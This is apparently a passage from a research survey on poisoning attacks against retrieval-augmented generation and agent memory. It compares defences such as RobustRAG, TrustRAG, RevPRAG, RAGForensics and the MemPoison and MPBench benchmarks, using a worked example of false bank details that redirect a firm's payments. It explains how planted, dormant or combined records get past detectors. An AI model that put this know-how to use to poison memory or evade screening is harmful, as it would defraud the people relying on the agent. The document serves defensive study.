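where *C* is the average score for sensitivity and trust in the source. *N* is the average for the other four points: whether the entry contradicts other memories, gives instructions, can be verified and has a clear future use. The policy rejects anything with *F* below 0.4. A second model then looks for signs that the content has manipulated the first.

Suppose the furniture maker's manager emails that the workshop will close early on Friday. If the entry passes the vulnerability check and has *C* at 0.9 and *N* at 0.8, then *F* is 0.86 and the agent may save it. The policy might reject a genuine notice of a supplier's new bank details, because the notice could change where the agent sends money and the model might therefore give it a low vulnerability score.

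The polite attacks were harder to detect. The strictest policy alone let an average of 15% of them into memory with three of the models. It let in 77% with the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, because this small model did the detailed scoring poorly. Adding the retrieval screen reduced the share of attacks that changed the agent's behaviour to below 12% on average, and to 20% with Llama. The two looser policies let most of the attacks into memory, but the screen then stopped many of them.

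To check whether the stricter settings made the agent less useful, the researchers tested what it could still recall and do after the simulated week, including whether it noticed changed deadlines and contact details. For A-Mem, the memory system they discuss in most detail, the stricter settings mostly lowered the F1 score by 0.01 to 0.04. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the agent's answers match the correct ones. The agent chose tools about as accurately as before.

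That drop is small given that the policy stopped most of the attacks, but it was larger for some combinations. Llama blocked many legitimate entries, and ExpeL generally became less useful as the policy became stricter. The tests also don't show how many genuine entries the policy rejected, and losing one genuine change of bank details could matter more to a firm than a small drop in an average score.

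The researchers chose the formula's weights by intuition and tested the defence only against attackers who didn't know about it. An attacker who did know might do considerably better, as happened with Kimi K2.6 in *Hidden in Memory*.

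## Detecting poisoned documents in retrieval

Research on detecting poisoned documents began before most of the work on agent memory, and much of it responds to the attack in *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024). The attackers added false texts to a collection of about 2.7 million so that a model would give answers they had chosen to particular questions. With five texts per question, the attack succeeded 97% of the time on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries answered from Wikipedia. The attackers could neither read the collection nor query the model.

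Zou and colleagues also tried simple defences, such as rewording the user's question and flagging passages with high perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. These were not enough, because the planted texts read like ordinary prose. In October 2026, Kumar and Sahaym reported in *Ranking Is Not Deciding* that a perplexity threshold missed all of the original PoisonedRAG passages.

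According to *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), the attack works only when poisoned texts outnumber those with the correct answer among the retrieved passages. But a system that retrieves five passages may retrieve only the attacker's five texts.

### Answering from each passage separately

Ordinary RAG puts all the retrieved passages into one context, where a single bad passage can change the whole answer. RobustRAG, from Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, keeps them apart:

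1. **Isolate.** The software divides the passages into small groups, by default one passage per group.
2. **Answer.** The model answers the question from each group separately, or replies that it doesn't know.
3. **Combine.** For multiple-choice questions, the most common answer wins. For short answers, the software counts the keywords, at most once per answer, and drops the rare ones. The model then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing the passages again.

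A second version, for longer texts, combines the model's next-word probabilities from each group. No probability can exceed 1, so one passage has only a limited effect on the total.

RobustRAG relies on useful clean passages outnumbering poisoned ones. When they do, it can sometimes guarantee the result. For example, if an attacker controls two passages and the leading answer is more than two votes ahead among the clean ones, nothing the attacker writes can change the winner. Xiang and colleagues call the share of questions with a guaranteed correct answer certified accuracy.

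The tests used 100 questions from each question-answering dataset, each with ten passages from Google Search, one of them poisoned. On two 7-billion-parameter models, certified accuracy was 69–71% for multiple-choice questions and 26–38% for short answers. Real attacks did less damage than the guarantee allows for. They succeeded in at most 15% of cases with the defence, compared with up to 97% on short-answer questions without it. When five of the ten passages were poisoned, certified accuracy fell to zero.

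RobustRAG doesn't label passages as poisoned, so it has no detection or false-positive rate. The nearest equivalent to a false-positive rate is the accuracy it loses when there is no attack. Xiang and colleagues report a loss of at most seven percentage points on question answering. They designed RobustRAG for questions that one passage can answer. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages, Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *TrustRAG* that RobustRAG lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 82% to 54%, below the 64% the model achieved without any documents.

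The two papers also report different running times. Xiang and colleagues measured 1.2 to 3.7 times the normal time, and Zhou and colleagues measured 11 to 12 times. The separate calls can run in parallel, which may explain part of the difference.

### Ten passages, two of them poisoned

Suppose the bookkeeper asks the furniture maker's agent how many days the firm has to pay the timber supplier. The agent retrieves ten passages, all from invoices that answer the question, but an attacker planted two of them. The eight genuine passages give 30 days and the two planted ones give 7, so 30 days wins the vote. The attacker can rewrite the planted passages in any way and will still have only two votes.

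The bookkeeper then asks which account takes deposits on special orders. The agent again retrieves ten passages, two of them planted, but this time seven don't mention deposits, so the model returns "I don't know" for each of those. One genuine letter gives the right account and the two planted passages give the fraudster's, so the fraudster's account wins by two votes to one.

The attacker controls a fifth of the passages in both cases, but two thirds of the useful passages in the second. Agreement between documents protects facts that many clean documents repeat, but the attacker can outvote the clean documents when few of them state the fact.

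The firm could require at least three matching answers. That would stop the fraudulent payment, but the agent could then never use a fact that appears in only one or two documents, even if nobody had attacked it.

RobustRAG's keyword threshold, by contrast, becomes looser when few passages produce an answer. It is the smaller of α*n* and β, where *n* is the number of passages that produced an answer. Xiang and colleagues set α to 0.2 and β to 3 for short answers. For the deposit question, *n* is 3 and the threshold is 0.6, so every keyword passes. For the invoice question, the threshold is 2, but "7 days" would still reach the final step alongside "30 days". These settings suit the main tests, which use a single poisoned passage. A firm expecting two would need stricter settings.

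### Comparing passages with one another

TrustRAG is designed to remove poisoned passages before they can form a majority. Zhou and colleagues assume that texts planted for the same question will resemble one another more than independent clean passages do, because the attacker wrote them in the same way for the same purpose.

The first stage converts the retrieved passages to vectors and sorts them into two groups with k-means, a standard clustering method. If a group's vectors are suspiciously close together, the filter checks how many words the passages share. Low overlap suggests that the group mixes clean and poisoned text, so the filter keeps it. Otherwise, the filter discards the group.

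In the second stage, the model writes down information relevant to the question from its training. It compares this with the remaining passages, sets aside those that conflict or seem irrelevant, and answers from whichever source seems more reliable.

Zhou and colleagues tested TrustRAG on three question-answering datasets. The table gives attack success rates for Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions.

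| Poisoned passages | No defence | RobustRAG | TrustRAG, first stage only | TrustRAG, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 73% | 27% | 50% | 9% |
| 2 of 5 | 93% | 46% | 2% | 1% |
| 3 of 5 | 97% | 63% | 3% | 1% |
| 4 of 5 | 98% | 75% | 19% | 1% |
| 5 of 5 | 98% | 83% | 6% | 2% |

TrustRAG's first stage looks for retrieved passages that resemble each other, so it does little against a single poisoned passage. RobustRAG becomes less effective as the number of poisoned passages grows. *ShieldRAG* (November 2026) reported the same pattern with a mixture of attacks. When the number of poisoned documents per question rose from one to five, the attack success rate on one dataset increased from 22% to 84% against RobustRAG, but only from 12% to 21% against TrustRAG.

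In the last row, the model using TrustRAG answered 83% of the questions correctly even though all five passages were poisoned. It can't have gotten the answers from the passages, and it answered 70% correctly with no documents at all. Much of the protection therefore comes from facts in Wikipedia that the model had already learned. That protection doesn't extend to private facts, such as which account takes the timber supplier's deposits.

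*CamoDocs*, an attack paper from August 2026, tested TrustRAG on NeoQA, where the answers depend on retrieval. With no attack, TrustRAG cut accuracy from 29% to 6%. For a private document collection, this loss could matter more than TrustRAG's success against attacks on general-knowledge questions.

Zhou and colleagues do not report a false-positive rate for TrustRAG's filter. When Kumar and Sahaym ran the released version on the original PoisonedRAG passages, it removed 99.6% of the poisoned passages and 12% of the clean ones. In a separate comparison on financial documents, the filter removed 67% of the clean passages. TrustRAG also roughly doubles the running time.

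Some detectors look for contradictions between passages instead of similarities. *Trustworthy RAG* (2026) reports that this produced no false positives, but each run had only 15 poisoned samples. Kumar and Sahaym tested another contradiction filter, which missed 94% of the poisoned passages on general questions and removed 46% of the clean ones. A contradiction doesn't show which passage is false, and *Trustworthy RAG* concludes that detecting a false claim that no other passage contradicts requires outside knowledge.

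### Estimating the reliability of sources

Another way to address the deposit problem is to give some sources' votes more weight than others. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much weight each source should get by checking the sources against one another, without human fact-checkers.

1. The system prepares a set of factual questions and answers each one from every source separately.
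2. It takes a vote on each question, with all sources counting equally at first.
3. It calculates each source's reliability, *w*, as the share of its answers that match the winning ones. Questions on which a source has nothing to offer don't count.
4. It gives each source a new weight, *v* = *Nw* − 1, where *N* is the number of sources, and repeats the vote until the weights settle.

Suppose the deposit question draws on ten sources. The genuine letter comes from a source with a reliability of 0.9, which gives it a weight of 8. The planted passages come from two sources with a reliability of 0.3, which have a weight of 2 each, so the genuine account outweighs the false one by 8 to 4. But if the attacker has broken into two trusted mailboxes that also score 0.9, the false account outweighs the genuine one by 16 to 8.

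The method assumes that reliable sources tend to agree and that past accuracy predicts future accuracy. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that a hacked account breaks the second assumption. They also warn that specialised topics may have too few sources for cross-checking, a likely problem for a small firm's records. The first assumption could also fail if enough hostile sources coordinated their answers, because all sources start with equal weight.

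The main tests simulated sources of varying reliability on three question-answering datasets, using 200 questions per dataset to estimate reliability and 1,400 to test the answers. In a harder test with nine sources, the hostile ones gave true information only 10% of the time. Plain voting deteriorated badly with more than four hostile sources, while weighted voting held up much better.

They also checked the estimates on real statements by two politicians and a social media account. For one politician, the estimated reliability was 0.18 and the share of true statements was 0.17. For the social media account, the figures were 0.66 and 0.74. This gap may be larger because the account's recent posts had less coverage elsewhere.

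The method scores sources instead of classifying documents, so the paper gives no detection or false-positive rates for poisoned documents. For each question, the system consults only the four most reliable sources that have relevant information. With 1,000 sources, it needed about nine model calls per question instead of 1,000, and accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) applies reliability earlier, by multiplying it into the score that determines which passages the system retrieves.

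### Reading the model's activations

The methods so far work with documents and answers. *RevPRAG* (Tan, Luan and colleagues, 2024) instead examines the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while it processes a text. The method is based on the assumption that activations differ between a correct answer and one that comes from poisoned passages.

To build the detector, Tan and colleagues first poison a RAG system and collect examples of both kinds of answer. For each example, they record every layer's activations at the last input token. They then train a small neural network to place examples of the same kind close together and examples of different kinds far apart. The detector gives a new answer the label of its nearest neighbour in a reference set, which normally contains 100 labelled examples.

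Across three datasets and five models, RevPRAG detected 97.0–99.9% of poisoned answers and wrongly flagged 0.1–7.0% of correct ones. It worked about as well when one of five passages was poisoned as when all five were. Checking an answer took about 0.002 seconds, but the method needs access to the model's internals, so customers with only API access can't use it.

These results are old and come from small models, the newest of which was Llama 3 8B. Tan and colleagues also used equal numbers of poisoned and clean examples in the timing test. Poisoned answers would normally be much rarer in a working system, which lowers precision. If one answer in 1,000 were poisoned, a detector that caught 98% of poisoned answers and wrongly flagged 1% of clean ones would be right in only about 9% of its alarms.

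The detector may be partly recognising wrong answers in general, because all its clean examples are correct answers from accurate documents. LLM Factoscope, a tool for detecting a model's own factual errors, caught 94–95% of the poisoned answers in the same comparison, which also suggests this. Tan and colleagues didn't test wrong answers from honest but outdated documents, such as the old draft of the timber contract. The detector also doesn't identify which document caused the problem when it flags an answer.

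### Tracing a bad answer to its documents

RAGForensics starts after something has gone wrong. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, assume that a user notices a wrong answer and reports it with the question. The system then searches for the documents responsible:

1. It retrieves the five passages that best match the question.
2. A language model judges whether each passage pushes towards the reported answer, regardless of whether that answer is true.
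3. The system sets aside the passages that do and retrieves again from what remains.
4. It stops once it has found five passages that the judge considers harmless.

The test used 50 reported answers for each combination of three attacks and three datasets. RAGForensics classified at least 97.4% of the passages correctly. It missed at most 3.2% of the poisoned ones and wrongly flagged 0.4–2.7% of the harmless ones. In two further tests, the attacker knew how the system worked and tried to disguise the texts. The highest miss rate rose to 4.7% and the highest false-positive rate to 4.3%.

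The system calls the judge only when somebody complains. If the first five passages are all poisoned and the next five are clean, handling the complaint takes ten calls.

RAGForensics has an advantage over the other detectors because the reported answer indicates what to look for. Relying on the report also limits it to attacks that aim for a particular answer. Zhang and colleagues note that it can't trace an attack that only causes random errors. It also can't start searching until someone notices the wrong account number.

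Some wrong answers come from the model itself. To identify these, Zhang and colleagues propose removing the suspect passages and asking the question again. If the answer stays the same, they conclude that no attack caused it. This test doesn't distinguish a poisoned document from one that contains an honest mistake. The old contract draft leads the model to the wrong payment terms just as a planted one would, so the judge would probably flag both. If a user wrongly reported a correct answer, the system could remove the documents that support it. A firm should have someone review the flagged passages before deleting them.

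*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) proposes tracing an answer to individual tokens in the retrieved documents.

### Problems with the test sets

Kumar and Sahaym's study gives reason to be cautious about many of the earlier detection rates. They reviewed 21 published evaluations and found that in at least 13, the poisoned texts had an artificial surface feature that could identify them as poisoned. TrustRAG and RAGForensics were among the eight evaluations with one such feature, and RobustRAG was among five with another. The TrustRAG paper describes its tests as free of the first feature, but the released code includes it. Kumar and Sahaym couldn't tell from the published material whether RevPRAG's poisoned texts had such a feature.

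Kumar and Sahaym then removed the feature from the original PoisonedRAG passages and changed nothing else. The retriever still found 93% of them, so the attack doesn't depend on the feature. But RAGuard, a filter from *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025), relied on it to detect poisoned passages, and the share it missed rose from 19% to 76% in their reimplementation. TrustRAG's released filter still removed 98% of the poisoned passages from the same mixed set. In another test, on medical texts, a different surface change raised the miss rate of TrustRAG's first stage from zero to 83%.

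Twelve of the 21 evaluations don't give a false-positive rate at the threshold the detector would use in practice. Some papers instead report AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random poisoned passage a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. A detector can rank passages well by this measure and still miss most of the poisoned ones, because a working filter has to apply a fixed cut-off. After a surface change, Kumar and Sahaym's own experimental detector still had an AUROC of 0.953 but missed 98.6% of poisoned passages because they scored below the cut-off.

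The experiments were small, with 40 questions per condition in the main comparison and one small retrieval model. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but the drops are too large to dismiss for that reason.

Attack success rates can also hide harm that a defence causes. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) compared answers to the same questions with and without a defence. Existing defences prevented some attacks, but they also introduced the attacker's answer in some cases where it had not appeared without them. The ranking of the defences also changed with the criterion for success.

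*Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting RAG systems, finds that defences that appear to work routinely fail against attackers who know about them. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) points to the same pattern in older work on image classifiers and other models, where one study broke ten detection methods and another broke seven of nine defences. Defences can still fail with newer models. In the *CamoDocs* tests on GPT-5.4-mini, an existing attack called CorruptRAG succeeded in 32% of cases against RobustRAG and 19% against TrustRAG.

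### From answering questions to taking actions

Zou and colleagues included an agent among the systems they attacked, but the five detection papers evaluate the text a model produces, not its actions. Some of the methods would carry over to simple actions. Before making a payment, for example, the office agent could look up the account number as a separate question, answer it from each document independently, and use the most common answer. A longer task is harder to divide this way because each tool call depends on the results of the previous ones. Ten separate runs might produce ten different but reasonable plans, with no obvious way to combine them.

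The bigger difficulty is that agents often work with private facts recorded in one or two places. The datasets in these studies draw mostly on Wikipedia and the web, where many pages repeat the same fact. An account number in the firm's own files is more like the deposit question, and the model has no knowledge of its own to use instead.

A poisoned document has no effect until someone asks a question that retrieves it, so the question acts as a kind of implicit trigger. A detector that runs at every retrieval can handle this delay because the document and the wrong answer appear in the same request. The five papers don't test cases where an agent reads content in one request and acts on it in a later one.

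In the earlier example, the agent files a price list on Monday and saves the list's false bank details as a note. It files the list correctly, so RevPRAG would have no wrong answer to detect. TrustRAG's first stage would have no other document to compare the list with. A vote on where to file the list wouldn't involve the account number, and the supplier's record of accurate documents would give the list a high reliability score.

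On Thursday the money goes to the fraudster, and the bookkeeper eventually reports it. RAGForensics could help if the firm ran it on the agent's notes as well as its documents, since the note clearly points to the wrong account. But it would have to find the price list as well as the note. Otherwise the list would stay in the folder, and the agent could save the same account number again the next time it read the file.

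## Screening entries before they are stored in memory

The office agent did no harm on Monday when it saved the false bank details from the price list. If software had checked the note first, the firm might have prevented Thursday's payment. Checking an entry before the agent stores it is called write-time detection. An entry that never reaches memory can't affect any later task. But while the check can examine the proposed entry, its source and whatever the memory already holds, it can't examine the request that will eventually retrieve the entry, because nobody has made that request yet.

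### From storage to later harm

Dash and colleagues designed the MPBench benchmark (June 2026) to measure the storage and later use of planted content separately. It has 3,240 attack cases, with 600 for each of five classes and 240 for harmful skills, which apply only to HERMES. In each case, the agent encounters planted content while doing an ordinary job, such as handling email or running a script. A language model then judges whether anything in the agent's memory carries the attacker's meaning. In a new session, the researchers make a related request and check whether the stored entry changes the agent's behaviour.

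The storage rates given earlier average 34% for OpenClaw and 67% for HERMES. The next table shows how often the stored entries took effect. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all attempts that got through both stages.

| Planted content | OpenClaw: effect if stored | OpenClaw: both stages | HERMES: effect if stored | HERMES: both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An order to store something | 44.2% | 8.1% | 86.3% | 36.8% |
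| An order that depends on a later reply | 13.8% | 9.4% | 92.8% | 70.5% |
| One claim repeated in the material | 11.3% | 5.1% | 69.9% | 59.5% |
| A fabricated fact or policy | 5.9% | 0.5% | 42.1% | 27.2% |
| A record of a task that never happened | 11.7% | 3.7% | 35.5% | 26.0% |
| A task that becomes a harmful skill | Not applicable | Not applicable | 61.7% | 36.0% |

HERMES looks about twice as vulnerable as OpenClaw when only storage is measured. Over both stages, about 44% of attempts succeeded on HERMES and 5% on OpenClaw, counting only the five classes that apply to both agents.

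Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to HERMES saving to memory more freely and loading its memory automatically. HERMES also condenses its memory at only 2,200 characters, so planted content can easily trigger a summary. They conclude that agents that write and retrieve more freely are easier to poison. This is plausible, but the two agents differ in both respects, so comparing them can't show how much of the gap comes from writing.

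In the benchmark, the researchers gave the agent planted email, Slack and web content as a labelled block and told it to treat the block as untrusted. A deployed agent would get this content through a tool, perhaps without a warning, so its rates could differ from the benchmark's.

### Storing less

*Understanding Stage-Wise Utility-Risk Trade-offs in LLM Agent Memory* (Zang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence about permissive writing to memory, from an experiment that varied only how much an agent stored. The experiment used 200 questions and 11 models. For each question, one past interaction contained the fact needed for the right answer. In the poisoned version, a second interaction supported a wrong answer that the attacker had chosen.

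The software split each interaction into small units, and the agent's own model ranked them by how useful they seemed for future decisions. The agent stored only a top-ranked share of them in memory. When that share was below 30%, attacks almost never succeeded, but the agent answered at most 15–20% of the questions correctly even without an attack. Between 30% and 50%, correct answers rose to roughly 20–42%, and the attack success rate mostly stayed below 10%. Above 50%, the attack success rate rose steeply, reaching 37–64% when the agent stored everything.

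Storing less therefore works as a defence without having to recognise an attack, but it also makes the agent less useful. Developers can't use the experiment to decide exactly where to set the limit, because the software ranked the helpful and harmful interactions separately and kept the same share of each, whereas a real agent would choose among everything it had read. Zang and colleagues also looked at four existing memory systems. Those that retained more information had higher risk and did not reliably give more correct answers, although the systems also differ in other ways.

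Dash and colleagues recommend narrow rules about what an agent may store. The furniture maker could let its agent save delivery days and reference numbers from documents, but never bank details. That rule would have kept the false note out of memory. A genuine change of account would have to be entered elsewhere, such as in a supplier record that only the bookkeeper can edit.

### Four injection detectors

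A firm that wants its agent to save facts from documents needs a way to tell good entries from bad ones. Dash and colleagues tested four prompt injection detectors unmodified, then retrained or adapted three of them using memory poisoning data. PIGuard and CommandSans are small classifiers, with 86 million and 279 million parameters. DataFilter uses a model with 8 billion parameters and PromptArmor one with 70 billion.

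| Detector | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Strong-signal content detected | Weak-signal content detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.33% | 0.33% | 51.67% | 18.34% |
| DataFilter | 23.00% | 53.33% | 28.86% | 10.74% |
| CommandSans | 52.33% | 45.00% | 68.33% | 28.34% |
| PromptArmor | 67.67% | 1.00% | 84.44% | 42.50% |
| PIGuard, retrained | 47.67% | 5.33% | 48.33% | 46.66% |
| CommandSans, retrained | 61.00% | 8.67% | 72.78% | 43.33% |
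| PromptArmor, adapted | 61.60% | 2.67% | 74.45% | 42.34% |

DataFilter flagged harmless content more than twice as often as poisoned content, so using it here would be worse than using no filter. Unmodified CommandSans wrongly flagged nearly half of the harmless items. PromptArmor's overall rate of 67.67% depends on the mix of attacks in the test. If every attack used weak-signal content, the expected rate would be 42.5%.

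Retraining changed the overall detection rates by less than ten percentage points, and PromptArmor got slightly worse. Dash and colleagues infer that the weakness is structural, because weak-signal content looks like legitimate content. The last column makes that less certain, since PIGuard's detection of weak-signal content rose from 18% to 47% and CommandSans's from 28% to 43%. Both evidently learned something from retraining, but it may have been an artefact, because one model generated all the cases from templates. Kumar and Sahaym found that artificial features of this kind had inflated results for poisoned documents.

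### When poisoned entries are rare

Even a 1% false-positive rate can make most alarms false, as in the RevPRAG example. Nobody has measured the real proportion of poisoned entries, so suppose that one in 1,000 proposed entries is poisoned and that PromptArmor checks 100,000 entries at the rates in the table.

- Of the 100 poisoned entries, it flags about 68 and misses 32.
- Of the 99,900 harmless entries, it wrongly flags 999.
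- Only 68 of its 1,067 flags are correct, or about 6%.

In general, if *p* is the share of entries that are poisoned, *D* the detection rate and *F* the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is

*pD* / (*pD* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

With one poisoned entry in 100, about 41% of PromptArmor's flags would be correct. With one in 10,000, fewer than 1% would be.

When so few entries are poisoned, reducing false positives helps more than catching more attacks. If one entry in 1,000 is poisoned, catching every attack would raise the share of correct flags only from 6% to 9%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% instead would raise it to 40%.

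PromptArmor's 1% false-positive rate is uncertain. MPBench has 2,997 harmless examples, but every false-positive rate in the table is a multiple of a third of a percentage point, which suggests that the test used only 300 of them. In that case PromptArmor made three false alarms, and its true rate could be between about 0.2% and 2.9%. The share of its flags that are correct would then be between 2% and 25%.

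Whether 6% is acceptable depends on what happens to a flagged entry. If the office agent proposes 40 notes on each of 250 working days, that makes 10,000 a year, of which ten are poisoned. PromptArmor would catch about seven of the ten and raise 100 false alarms, or two a week. The bookkeeper could check two notes a week against their sources. Software that silently deleted every flagged note would lose 100 genuine ones a year.

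Harmless test items may not resemble an agent's normal work, so it helps to measure false alarms on ordinary material. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) ran defences on parts of five long conversations that contained no attacks. A filter for eight kinds of injection phrase blocked nothing. A language model that labelled each message as suspicious or benign blocked three of 750 (0.4%), the same three in every repeat of the test. It increased token use by 1.5%. Bhowmik detected no loss of accuracy, although the study was too small to rule out a loss of one or two percentage points.

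These low false-positive rates don't measure how well the check detects attacks, since a filter that never flags anything also has no false positives. The study also shows that blocking one message can change what the agent extracts from later messages. In one conversation, the check blocked a single message, and only 31% of the agent's answers still matched the unprotected agent's word for word.

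### Plain false statements

False statements in ordinary language that contain no instructions should be the hardest content for these detectors to catch. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested this on Aegis, memory software from the author's own company. Aegis screens each entry in four stages: format checks, a search for secrets such as passwords and card numbers, rules for recognising injections, and a language model classifier.

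Karunanidhi took 120 questions about a user's past conversations and, for each one, had a model write three short exchanges asserting a wrong answer. The model wrote them in one pass, without testing them against Aegis. Aegis refused none of the 360 exchanges. They made up 1.2% of the memory, but the agent's accuracy fell from 85% to 30%.

With the better of two language models in its final stage, Aegis flagged 83% of a set of indirect injections and wrongly flagged 3.5% of harmless texts containing words that often appear in attacks. Without the language model, it flagged 62% of the injections and 1.5% of the harmless texts. The search for secrets caught all of that 62% by reacting to strings that looked like passwords, and the injection rules caught none of the indirect attacks. The paper's abstract reports the 83% alongside the 1.5%, although the two figures come from different configurations.

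Two other detectors in the comparison flagged 43% of the same harmless text. An agent that screened its memory with either one might be unable to store much about computer security.

Karunanidhi argues that better training wouldn't close the gap, because a detector would need outside knowledge to recognise a false statement. This seems right for a check that reads each entry alone. But in these tests, the memory already held the genuine conversations with the correct answers, so a check that compared new entries with old ones could at least have found contradictions.

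### MemPoison's three levels

*MemPoison*, from July 2026, includes such a check. Its 1,227 cases cover the three levels described earlier: 353 have a single harmful record, 253 combine several plausible records, and 621 have a dormant record.

The researchers began with 12,760 candidate cases. Automatic filters and a selection step cut these to 2,575, and human reviewers then rejected 1,007 and marked 726 for major repairs. Most of the rejected cases were single-record attacks, which reviewers often rejected because the content was too obvious. The benchmark might therefore underestimate how well write-time checks work against careless single-record attacks.

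The tests covered ten models and three kinds of memory: intact chunks of text, separate facts, and notes with summaries. The paper reports a corruption rate, the share of poisoned tests where the agent's final answer matches the attacker's target. A program checks for a match by comparing words. On a sample of 800 responses, it agreed well with human judges when an answer was clearly right or clearly poisoned. But it labelled 63 responses as poisoned that both judges considered ambiguous, so the corruption rates may be somewhat too high.

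Without a defence, the corruption rate averaged 63%. It was highest for intact chunks (68%) and lowest for separate facts (57%), perhaps because splitting a planted message can separate its parts.

### Results by defence

The table below gives the corruption rate at each level. Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers when nothing has been planted.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Single record | Several records | Dormant record | Overall |
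|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.40% | 45.37% | 51.73% | 76.72% | 62.55% |
| Consistency check | 93.71% | 4.77% | 22.54% | 27.80% | 20.09% |
| Language model judge | 93.81% | 12.11% | 22.42% | 19.23% | 17.84% |
| Novelty filter | 94.02% | 41.07% | 20.41% | 54.07% | 43.39% |
| PromptGuard (injection classifier) | 93.27% | 12.57% | 30.38% | 35.11% | 27.65% |
| Erasing suspicious passages, then rechecking | 93.12% | 10.78% | 30.49% | 36.12% | 27.67% |
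| Judging several altered copies | 93.20% | 9.24% | 31.35% | 37.55% | 28.13% |
| Input moderation | 93.60% | 14.74% | 31.63% | 39.63% | 30.82% |
| Memory sanitisation | 92.98% | 8.36% | 29.80% | 36.99% | 27.27% |
| Perplexity filter | 61.28% | 50.49% | 45.18% | 68.75% | 58.64% |
| Perplexity with novelty and meaning | 93.15% | 20.72% | 28.12% | 36.97% | 30.47% |
| Source weighting at retrieval | 93.98% | 43.70% | 17.04% | 71.79% | 52.42% |
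| Consistency, novelty and source weighting | 93.77% | 3.94% | 11.64% | 14.16% | 10.70% |

The perplexity filter performed badly because planted text often reads fluently, which is also why it performed badly in document retrieval. It also rejected useful technical details such as server names and settings. The combination in the last row did best, but it includes a defence that acts at retrieval, so its 10.7% does not measure write-time screening alone.

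The consistency check compares each proposed entry with trusted entries already in memory and calculates a risk score:

*r* = min(1, 0.45*a* + 0.35*s* + 0.20*u*)

Here *a* measures how many words the two entries share. The value of *s* is 1 if a detail such as an email address or web domain differs, and *u* is 1 if the new entry is worded as an update. The check rejects the new entry if its highest score against any trusted entry exceeds 0.58.

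Suppose the office agent has stored the email address of the timber supplier's accounts desk, and the supplier announces a new one. If *a* is 0.6, then *r* is 0.27 + 0.35 + 0.20 = 0.82, and the check rejects the change. It would also reject the change if the announcement came from a fraudster.

The clean accuracy of 93.71% doesn't measure how often the defences reject genuine updates. *MemPoison* writes the clean background straight into memory without applying the consistency check or the novelty filter, and the clean tests contain no later updates. As a separate control, the researchers tried a rule that rejected every update. The corruption rate fell to 3.7%, but the agent answered only 2.2% of questions that depended on a genuine update. The paper reports no equivalent figure for the consistency check, so the check's usefulness to a firm whose suppliers change their details is unknown.

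For defences with adjustable thresholds, the researchers aimed to keep 85% of a separate sample of harmless memories, a target false-positive rate of 15%. PromptArmor's rate in MPBench was far lower, at 1%. If one entry in 1,000 were poisoned, a detector with a 15% false-positive rate would be right in fewer than 1% of its alarms, even if it caught every attack.

### Measuring the influence of an entry

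To find out why some attacks survive, the researchers removed planted entries from the retrieved memories and reran the same request. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how closely it matched the attacker's target. The paper defines three measures from these scores.

**Single influence** is the drop in an answer's score when one entry is removed. If an answer scores 0.8 with a planted note and 0.3 without it, the note's single influence is 0.5.

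**Interaction** compares the effects of removing two entries separately and together. Suppose the full set of memories gives a score of 0.9. Removing only note A lowers it to 0.3, so A's influence is 0.6. Removing only note B lowers it to 0.4, so B's influence is 0.5. Removing both lowers it to 0.1, a joint effect of 0.8. The interaction is 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.8 = 0.3. A positive value means the separate effects overlap, as when the attack needs both notes and removing either one spoils it. If the notes were duplicates, removing one would change little and the interaction would be negative.

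**Activation shift** is an entry's influence on a request that meets its condition, minus its influence on an ordinary request. If a dormant note has an influence of 0.7 on the first request and 0.1 on the second, its shift is 0.6.

The researchers calculated averages for cases in which the planted content had reached the retrieved memories.

| Level | Drop in score when the planted content is removed | Further measure | Corruption rate before → after removal |
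|---|---|---|---|
| Single record | 0.266 | None | 37.4% → 1.1% |
| Several records | 0.478 | Interaction: 0.176 | 86.2% → 1.8% |
| Dormant record | 0.414 | Activation shift: 0.242 | 53.9% → 3.0% |

Some of these numbers are more encouraging than the paper suggests, because they imply that a write-time check may not need to catch every fragment of such an attack. If the averages for combined records cover the same cases, the two separate influences add up to 0.654, or about 0.33 each. Removing one fragment would then achieve roughly two thirds of the effect of removing both.

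The dormant records also had an influence of about 0.17 on ordinary requests, calculated by subtracting the shift of 0.242 from the influence of 0.414 at the trigger. Testing a new entry on a few routine tasks before storing it might therefore expose some of these records, though *MemPoison* doesn't try this.

The researchers also deleted the planted content from the memory and let the agent retrieve again. Between 90% and 96% of the poisoned answers became clean, but the researchers knew exactly which entries to delete. Yang and colleagues compare snapshots of an agent's memory over time and find planted content both in new entries and in previously harmless entries that have been rewritten. Screening would therefore have to cover edits as well as additions.

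### Is the blind spot structural?

*MemPoison* argues that write-time defences have a structural blind spot. The argument runs as follows:

1. A write-time check can see a proposed entry, its source and the current memory.
2. When an attack uses combined or dormant records, the harm depends on what the agent retrieves or is asked to do later.
3. The check must therefore either admit entries that look plausible, and let the attack through, or reject them and lose harmless information too.

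The first two steps are true almost by definition, but a write-time check can still have information to use against dormant records. The consistency check cut the corruption rate for these records from 76.72% to 27.80%, and it should have had little effect if it had no such information. The next table shows the reduction at each level relative to no defence.

| Defence | Single record | Several records | Dormant record |
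|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency check | 89% | 56% | 64% |
| Language model judge | 73% | 57% | 75% |
| Novelty filter | 9% | 61% | 30% |

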